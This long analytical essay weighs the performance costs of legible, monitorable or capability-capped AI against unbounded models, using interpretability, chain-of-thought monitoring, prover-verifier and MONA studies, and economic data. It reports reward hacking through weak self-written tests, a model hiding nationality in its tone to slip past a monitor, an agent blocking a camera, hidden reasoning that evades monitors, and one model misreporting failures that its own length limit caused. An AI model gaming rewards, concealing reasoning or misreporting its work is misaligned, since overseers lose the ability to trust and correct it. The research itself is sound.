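Here k̂ is the sum of the contributions from concepts that people have labeled, û is the sum from unlabeled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Each concept contributes its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the probability that the concept is active. A user can therefore see which concepts contributed to a word and switch off an unwanted one.

Guide Labs used this design for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average across benchmarks despite being trained with less computing, and came "within range" of models trained with 2 to 10 times as much. But LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023 and was far from the frontier even then. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the concept module's effect on performance.

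A better-controlled test does isolate the cost. Guide Labs trained models with and without the module, varying the training computing by a factor of a thousand. Some wrote one word after another, and others were diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several passes. The company then compared the lowest prediction error each family reached. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its summary of the paper of the same name, calls the cost "a fixed offset, not a growing tax".

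This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants to sell legible systems. But if the gap in prediction error stays fixed, a legible model needs an ever larger multiple of its rival's computing power to match it, because error falls more and more slowly as computing power grows. Suppose that the error that training can still remove falls as C^(−0.1), where C is computing power, and that the legible model always has 0.05 more error than its rival. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

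| Rival's removable error | Extra computing the legible model needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.9 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times |

In this example, going from 1.0 to 0.5 takes about a thousandfold increase in computing, as wide as the range Guide Labs tested. A performance penalty of this kind could look stable throughout the experiment and still become crippling beyond that range.

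It is also unclear how much of Steerling-8B people can read. The module comes after the main network, so it shows which concepts fed into a prediction but not how the network arrived at them. Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each word comes from the module, but the module contains unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. Guide Labs also seems to train the module so that its activity matches human labels, and a pseudonymous forum writer worries in *Steerling-8B* that a model trained this way might learn to display the right labels while something else drives its decisions. The company has published a few examples in which switching off a concept removed it from the output, which is some evidence that the labels matter, but a few examples cannot show that the labels account for everything behind the model's decisions.

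### The monitorability tax

Most leading models already write out part of their reasoning before answering, in a chain of thought that developers can read. Developers adopted this practice because it makes models more accurate, so up to a point this kind of legibility comes with better performance.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, and whether it contained everything the person would need to reach the same answer. A language model graded several frontier models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks, and the scores were high on both counts. The researchers note that the method does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

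OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers more ground and puts a price on readability. OpenAI called a model monitorable if a monitor, which is usually another AI model, can predict important facts about its behaviour. It built 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed something in the task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the change had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to work out which of a few possible methods the model had used, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. (In reinforcement learning,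 a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.)

OpenAI then trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same further training, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, probably because a large network can do more of its reasoning between one written word and the next, where nobody can read it. But the small model's long reasoning uses more compute, and OpenAI called this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

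To illustrate the tax with invented numbers, suppose the large model uses 10 units of computing to write 1,000 words and the small model uses 2.

| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning | Large model, same computing as the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Computing per answer | 10 units | 16 units | 16 units |
| Problems solved | 70% | 70% | 73% |
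| Misbehaviour the monitor catches | 60% | 85% | 65% |

A developer who switches from the first arrangement to the small model solves just as many problems and catches far more misbehaviour, but uses 60% more computing, which is the tax at equal ability. If the developer had instead used those 6 extra units to let the large model reason for longer, it would have solved 73% of the problems, so the tax at equal computing is three percentage points of ability. OpenAI uses "tax" in both senses, and described the loss of ability at equal computing as small. It left out waiting time, which could matter more to customers than either kind of tax. If the small model writes three times as fast as the large one, its users in this example still wait 2.7 times as long.

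The trade works only for problems the small model can solve. When the large model reasons at length about the hardest problems it can solve, there may be no smaller model that can match it, however long the smaller one reasons. So the monitorability tax is roughly proportional on ordinary work, but near the frontier it becomes a limit on which problems a developer who insists on the smaller model can solve.

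The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one of them was well off the trend. OpenAI measured ability on maths, science and coding problems much like those in training. Monitorability also varied between tests, and was very low on one that checked whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

For some uses, a developer can use less compute by asking a model a follow-up question after it has answered, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and monitoring the reasoning it writes before replying. The model generates this extra text only when the developer wants a closer look. OpenAI found that this improved monitoring, particularly when the original reasoning was short, and that the follow-up reasoning revealed more than the replies did. OpenAI described these results as preliminary.

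### Training for answers that people can check

Training a model only to get correct answers can make its reasoning harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on primary-school maths problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained model as on those from less trained versions.

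Kirchner and colleagues then tried training for "checkability". A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, pre-trained with about a thousandth of the compute, estimates whether they are correct. In each round, the researchers train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, then tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick stops working. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect solution from either prover.

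The method made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check, as well as for the verifier. Over successive rounds, contractors judged them faster and more accurately, until the solutions were as legible as the model's original ones. This surprised the researchers, because nobody had trained the model on human judgements of clarity.

Training the model to be legible gained half as much accuracy as training for correctness alone would have, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracy at 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only to be correct, so the legible model got twice as many problems wrong. Few customers who cared only about the answer would accept that, but a customer who intended to check every answer might.

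This is a single result on one set of easy problems with known answers, and it depended on the choice of verifier. Training became unstable and produced poor provers when the verifier was ten times weaker than the one used. A verifier as strong as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues said better settings might fix both problems.

Kim and Lee avoided almost all of the loss in accuracy by dividing the job between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator learns to rewrite the solver's work so that a weaker verifier can check it. During training, the translator loses reward if it writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small models that were already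 old, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow. They also noted that they had not let the single model reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

The translator has to reach the same answer as the solver, but it doesn't have to give the solver's actual reasons. This matters a great deal for cognitive emulation, though hardly at all for mathematical proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on how they were found. The solver is as opaque as before, so developers still cannot work out what else it might do. Kim and Lee's result may even weaken the commercial case for cognitive emulation. If an unbounded model can supply checkable answers with almost no loss of accuracy, customers who want only checkable answers don't need the underlying system to be readable.

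### Approving each step in advance

When a system acts over many steps, people also need to understand where its plan is going. *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a training method that rewards only steps whose purpose an overseer can see.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximises its present reward plus all the later rewards it can expect:

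r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Training can therefore reinforce an early step that looks pointless or harmless to people, so long as it pays off later. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it has no incentive to learn one that the overseer would not recognise as sensible.

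Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass, so it earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. This suggests that legibility can improve performance when the reward is faulty.

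In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the rigged data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA agent was less accurate, but it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, which the designers had forbidden. The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to block it, and the MONA agent did not.

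Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA can miss good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. None of the three experimental settings contained a strategy that was both excellent and baffling, so the experiments did not measure this loss. The experiments were also designed to provoke cheating, which favours MONA. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could not yet do enough harm to justify giving up good strategies.

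MONA limits an agent's performance, but the agent can still outperform its overseer because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. An overseer can raise the limit by consulting a research team or a prediction market, though this costs more and carries some risk that the experts will reward a trick without pointing it out. In the strictest version, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the job themselves. This is close to Conjecture's human ceiling, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably too conservative.

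### What a rival could gain by leaving words out

A competitor who doesn't care about legibility can let a model reason without writing anything down. In a normal chain of thought, the model reduces its hidden state to one word or word fragment at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. Much of that extra capacity may be useless for reasoning, but it gives researchers a reason to try having models reason with hidden states instead of text.

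*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input without turning it into a word. This let the model consider several possible next steps at once, where a written chain of thought would have committed it to one. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching, and offered a better balance of accuracy and computing. A competitor limited to legible reasoning would be at a disadvantage on such tasks. The paper did not show a similar advantage for reasoning in general.

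Work in 2026 has not established that hidden reasoning has a large advantage at the frontier. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and CODI, which trains a model to imitate the hidden states of another model that reasons in words. The models tested ranged in size from GPT-2, released in 2019, to one with 4 billion weights. Experiments at that scale can show how hidden reasoning is organised, but they are weak evidence of what a leading developer would gain from it.

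Developers can also add hidden computation to a model that still reasons in words. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces each word, so it can do more computation without having more weights. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether this makes models harder to monitor, using versions of a model called Ouro with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights. In one legal task where the monitor saw only the model's actions, the smaller version's monitorability score fell from 93% with four loops to 69% with six and 32% with eight, while the larger version's score rose slightly, from 96% to 99%. When the monitor read the chain of thought instead, extra loops made little difference on five of the tasks, but they reduced monitorability on logic, science and engineering questions in a test of the models' ability to conceal their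 reasoning.

So a rival may gain some of the benefit of hidden reasoning while keeping much of its written reasoning readable, which would reduce the advantage of a fully legible system. The size of that benefit is still uncertain. OpenAI asked researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible, and presumably expects some developers to find a reason not to. The clearest measured gain from dropping legibility is still the 20 percentage points in the 2024 maths experiment. That model still reasoned in words, and its accuracy rose because it was not rewarded for being understandable.

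### From ingredients to a whole system

In all these experiments, the loss in performance or efficiency depends heavily on how much of the system people need to understand. Answers can be made checkable with almost no loss, readable reasoning takes a moderate amount of extra computing, and readable wiring is prohibitively inefficient with present methods. This is bad for cognitive emulation, which needs the deeper kinds of legibility to justify a limit on what the system can do.

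The tasks are also short and mostly easy to mark. They involve choosing between two pieces of Python, solving a school maths problem, or making a decision in two steps. A small loss of reliability at each step would matter much more in a long project. A legible system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 independent steps without error 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a rival that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A legible system might make up some of this difference because people could find and repair its mistakes, but none of these experiments measured that.

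None of them tested a full cognitive emulation either, which would incur several of these penalties at once. The penalties might multiply: a design that needs 1.7 times the computing for readable concepts and 1.6 times for longer reasoning would need about 2.7 times in all. They might also overlap, since a system built from small readable programs may not need a readable neural network of the same size. But even Voyager's readable programs came from an opaque model, and the total penalty will remain unknown until somebody builds a system without one at its centre.

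## How much value is lost by stopping at the human level?

Even if legible reasoning had no drawbacks, a cognitive emulation would still stop near human ability, and its buyers would lose whatever value lies above that. Conjecture thought they would not lose much. Leahy and Alfour wrote that people want AI to carry out instructions one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, and that most companies and most human mental work depend on such instructions. Today's economy already relies on human cognition, so a system that reproduced human cognition should capture most of the value. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further and claims that limited systems would give nearly all the benefits of AI.

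AI can create value by doing existing work more cheaply, by doing it faster and in many copies, or by doing what no person can do. The argument that stopping at the human level loses little value is strong for cheaper work but much weaker for work no person can do, which a human-level ceiling rules out by definition. For speed and copies, the loss depends on whether the ceiling limits them.

### Doing existing work more cheaply

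Suppose a firm spends £100,000 a year checking invoices. A system that checks them as well as the staff do, for £10,000, saves the firm £90,000. A far more intelligent system at the same price saves the same £90,000, because an invoice is either right or wrong and the staff already judged nearly all of them correctly.

Much of the value of human-level AI is still unrealized, because unbounded models remain below the human level on a lot of paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is a fast rise, but a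 system with ordinary professional ability would still have done better on 84% of the projects than the best unbounded model tested.

The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tried to hand its own work to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six models on jobs such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of responses from the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard.

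Hong and colleagues count a task scored at 65% as failed, because somebody still has to find and fix every mistake. Much office work has a pass mark like this. A system well below it is worth little, a system just above it is worth a lot, and further ability adds little. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Since people set pass marks by what people can do, a system that stopped at the human level would already provide most of the value.

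Stopping at the human level loses some value because humans and AI are good at different things. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a model that matches experts at many computer tasks but falls well behind people in parts of others. If designers cap every skill at the human level, they give up abilities that unbounded models already have, such as wide recall of the scientific literature. They could keep those abilities by capping only general ability, but they would then have to justify a limit on a very uneven system.

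### Bottlenecks that more ability does not remove

Extra ability is also worth less when something else limits the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A standard formula for speeding up part of a process gives a rough idea of what still better coding would add. If coding takes a share f of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it k times as fast, releases rise by a factor of

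1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

A 180% rise in coding activity corresponds to a k of 2.8, and a 30% rise in releases implies that f is about 0.36. On those figures, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The estimate is crude, partly because 180% was the largest increase the researchers found and partly because more code is not the same as faster coding. If the typical speed-up was smaller, coding must be a larger share of the job, and speeding it up further could raise releases by more than 56%.

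The remaining 64% of the time goes to work such as reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build. A human-level system could do much of this, so a firm might gain more from competence across the whole job than from brilliance at one part. That favours a design like cognitive emulation. Neither kind of system can remove some other bottlenecks. Customers have limited time to try new software, and a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. A superhuman chemist could still help by proposing drugs that fail less often, but each trial would take about as long as before.

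### Chess, where there is no pass mark

A capability ceiling loses far more value in a contest, where being good enough means being better than the opponent. Chess offers the cleanest measurements. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a chess program called Maia to choose the move a person would choose, rather than the best one. They made nine versions from games on the website Lichess, each for players of a particular strength, with ratings from about 1100 to about 1900. Maia correctly predicts these players' next move about half the time, more often than strong engines do.

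The strongest engines, such as Stockfish, have ratings around 3,600 on lists that compare computer programs. In the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A gap of 1,700 points between a 1900-level Maia and the best engine means about one point in 18,000 games. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so the figure is only a rough guide, but nobody would bet on Maia.

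More than half of that gap lies within the human range. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, peaked at 2882, roughly 1,000 rating points above the strongest Maia and 700 below the engines. A ceiling at the level of the best human therefore gives up much less than one at the level of a good amateur, and proposals to build "human-level" AI rarely specify which level. Still, a player rated 700 points below the engines would lose nearly every match against them, scoring on average a little under two points from 100 games.

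A model trained to imitate people can also exceed their level. Maia's developers note that each version plays somewhat better than the players it learned from. It chooses the move that such players make most often, which filters out many of their individual blunders.

Maia is still useful to learners, who may prefer an opponent that makes human mistakes, and to teachers, who may want to know which mistakes to expect. But a professional preparing for a tournament uses the strongest engine available. Buyers in other competitive fields, such as securities trading or computer security, would probably also choose the strongest system.

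Designers might recover some of the loss by teaching people what a superhuman system has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected, and treated each pattern in its internal numbers that separated the two as a possible concept. They then discarded any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and any that human games already contained.

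Four top grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions and tried new positions built on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. The sample is tiny, and some of the gain may have come from warming up, but the result is good evidence that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge.

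The method requires someone to build the superhuman system before researchers can extract anything from it, which is awkward for anyone who wants bounded AI to replace the unbounded kind. That may be acceptable for a program that only plays chess, but it is harder to accept for a general system. The researchers also kept only what a weaker player could learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength a weaker player could never learn.

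### Doing what no person can do

The mathematics of 2026 is the clearest example of value above the human level. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. More proofs followed, including some from Google.

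The monetary value of this result is hard to estimate, because a proof earns almost nothing when it appears and its uses may take decades to emerge. The result matters more here as a sign of what a ceiling would exclude. If AI can settle a question that defeated the best mathematicians for over 160 years, it can perhaps do something comparable for batteries or cancer, and a system that thinks no better than a good scientist might never do so. People who expect most of AI's benefits to come from such discoveries will think a human-level ceiling loses a great deal of value, even if it saves money on routine work such as invoices.

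The proof also shows how superhuman work can become more legible after the fact. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. At 1,000 lines a day, a reader would need about 70 working years for the original and about 15 weeks for the short version, though shortening the proof did not make Claude itself any less opaque.

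Ability above the human level has so far appeared mainly where a computer can check the answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was a single comparison, but it fits a result from the evaluation nonprofit METR. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

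Limiting an AI's domain rather than its ability would keep some of the value of superhuman abilities, including AlphaFold's protein predictions. A cognitive emulation would have to do without such abilities or call on them as separate tools.

### Ceiling, lag and proportional costs on one scale

The value lost to a capability ceiling also depends on how quickly other systems improve. METR measures progress by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

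The table below assumes that the trend continues and compares the frontier with three other systems. One has a horizon capped at 8 hours, one reaches every level a year after the frontier, and one always has half the frontier's horizon. The number in brackets is how many times longer the frontier's horizon is than that system's.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 27 hours | 272 hours | about 2,700 hours |
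| Capped at 8 hours (ceiling cost) | 8 hours (3.4) | 8 hours (34) | 8 hours (about 340) |
| One year late (lag cost) | 2.7 hours (10) | 27 hours (10) | 272 hours (10) |
| Half the frontier (proportional cost) | 13.5 hours (2) | 136 hours (2) | about 1,370 hours (2) |

The capped system starts well ahead of the one delayed by a year, but the delayed one overtakes it in less than six months. A developer choosing between a permanent cap and a year's delay should therefore prefer the delay, even though it looks three times worse on the first day. This counts against any design with a fixed cap, including cognitive emulation, which also has a lag.

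On a steady exponential trend, a fixed delay is equivalent to a fixed proportional loss. A system that is L months late always has 2^(−L/3.6) of the frontier's horizon, so a system that is a year late always has about a tenth. The two differ when the pace of progress changes. If horizons doubled only once a year, a system that was a year late would have half the frontier's horizon instead of a tenth, while a system built to have half the frontier's horizon would still have half. The capped system would still fall further behind, but more slowly. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, also put growth at about ten times a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

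### Why a time horizon is not economic value

A system that is 34 times behind on this scale is not necessarily worth a thirty-fourth as much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. Time horizon has unequal steps even as a measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

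The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human working times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 8-hour cap means a real working day, the capped system would still be behind after a year, but the factor could be anywhere from 15 to 78.

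METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly about software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses how little these tasks resemble ordinary work, in which people deal with one another, run short of resources and face consequences for their mistakes. METR agrees with much of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an AI with an 8-hour horizon to a new employee or a contractor who has never seen the project, not to someone who has worked on it for years, and warns that such an AI could not automate all jobs.

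In October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore at most a few hours, far below 27 hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% reliability, agents manage only 16-minute tasks at OpenAI and 9-minute tasks at Google.

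So a system that could really complete half of the 8-hour tasks at OpenAI would have been better in October than what OpenAI was using. Its owner would not yet have lost anything on that work by capping it at that level. That might soon change, because the success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from only 13% in March.

Buyers pay for finished work, and most of that work is short or can be divided into short pieces. A firm with 10,000 one-hour jobs a week gains little from a model that can also do a month-long job. For a firm with a year-long engineering project, the 8-hour system may be useless, or a manager may be able to divide the project into 8-hour parts. The financial cost of a ceiling therefore depends on how well people can divide long work, which nobody has measured across the economy.

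### Are many fast copies still bounded?

A company that can run one human-level system can usually run thousands. METR finds that when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a test in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 copies for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. If 1,000 copies worked around the clock, they put in 192,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work for one person.

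Speed and copies could therefore recover much of the value lost to the ceiling, but they also raise the most serious objection to calling a human-level system bounded. A hundred thousand competent engineers who never sleep and think ten times as fast as people can do things that no single engineer can. Safety depends on what the whole system can do. Mateusz makes the same point by distinguishing a model's abilities from those of the joint system built around it, which can be greater.

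Defenders of a human ceiling can reply that adding more human-level workers doesn't so easily produce better-than-human work. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems can be shared out. A long debugging job can't be, since each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Copies of a single model might do worse than that crowd, because they tend to share blind spots.

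The reply works better against copies than against speed, because a chess player with ten times as long to think can examine far more variations and usually plays better. The reply also assumes that hard problems need better thinking rather than more of it, which a recent result puts in doubt. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. It isn't clear whether the agents succeeded because each was an exceptional mathematician or because together they put in about 880,000 hours. If it was the hours, enough human-level copies could also have solved the problem. Limiting each copy to human-level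 ability would then give up much less value than it seems to, but it would also provide much less safety.

A developer who wants to justify an upper limit has to limit the number of copies, their speed and how they communicate, as well as the ability of each one. Some of these limits lose more value than others. Suppose a project needs 10,000 hours of work, of which 500 have to be done in sequence and the rest can be divided perfectly among copies. At human speed, 100 copies finish in 595 hours and 1,000 copies in about 510, so a limit of 100 copies gives up very little. If the 100 copies work ten times as fast, they finish in about 60 hours, so a limit on speed gives up much more.

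Speed also makes supervision difficult. Those 100 fast copies do 1,000 hours of human work every hour. Even if a supervisor can check the reasoning ten times as fast as a person could have produced it, keeping up would take 100 supervisors, and their wages would use up much of the saving. The developer could check only a sample or have other AI systems do the checking, but then no person would read most of the reasoning, however legible it was.

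## Do buyers choose limited systems, and do the limits last?

Businesses often limit their AI agents heavily, but most of these limits restrict how they use the model rather than what it can do. A hospital might let an agent look up insurance policies and draft requests, but require a clerk's approval before it sends anything. The underlying model could still write software or look for security holes with the right tools. Such bounded deployment is much easier to find than demand for capability-bounded designs.

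### How far businesses let agents run

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how companies build the agents they use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and ran an online survey. At least three researchers independently coded the notes from each interview. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main analysis uses the 86 about systems in production or a pilot.

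Of these deployed agents, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent does each task by itself, but people set the order and the goals.

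These percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their professional networks and events for people who build agents. They advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams work, not as exact shares of the market. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025.

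### Why they set limits

The main reason for the limits was reliability. When Pan and colleagues asked about the biggest challenge in development, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. When asked why they had built an agent, 80% said to increase productivity and 12% said to reduce risk. In interviews, teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agent's plans varied unpredictably, and runs with many steps took too long.

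Teams took precautions against ordinary accidents. For example, one agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only read from them and write reports for engineers. Such precautions are sensible, but they have little to do with the fear of superintelligence that motivated cognitive emulation.

The reason for a limit affects how long it will last. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nobody repairs them. The longest run that still succeeds with probability s is then

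n = ln s / ln p.

A team that wants 90% of runs to succeed can allow about 10 steps if each step works 99% of the time, and about 105 steps if each works 99.9% of the time. So a team that limits its agent to 10 steps for reliability has good reason to allow 100 once the model makes a tenth as many mistakes. A team worried about dangerous capabilities might lower the limit instead, since a more reliable agent can also do more harm.

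One interview fits this explanation. The only team that let its agent explore freely kept it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and ran strict automated tests on its work before using it. Software could catch mistakes, so people didn't have to approve each step. Pan and colleagues think human oversight may still last as a deliberate design principle. That seems most likely in areas like personnel work and legal compliance, where no automated test can measure whether an answer is good.

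Two-thirds of survey respondents could wait minutes or longer for a response, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Customers like these could probably tolerate the longer reasoning of legible systems, which makes up the monitorability tax.

### Strong models in tight workflows

The interviewed teams mostly bought the strongest models they could get, which suggests that businesses don't want less capable ones. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed-source models, and ten named models from Anthropic or OpenAI that were then state of the art. Engineers tried the most powerful models available to them and chose whichever performed best. They said running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work.

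Some teams did use cheaper models. Three used open models, either because they had too much work to send to an expensive model or because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data. One of the three had adapted a model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on chips the company already owned. Among the teams using several models, one sent simple subtasks to small models and kept a powerful one for complex reasoning. In the survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, though only 22 people answered that question.

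In these cases, buyers chose based on cost or privacy. A small model may happen to be safer, but a buyer who chose it for its price will replace it when a stronger model becomes cheap enough.

Some teams in the study kept using an old model after a better one came out, because they had built their instructions and tests around its behavior and an upgrade could break them. This is the study's closest example of buyers preferring a less capable system, and they chose it for predictability. A capability-bounded system could offer that, but so could an unbounded model whose supplier promised not to change it.

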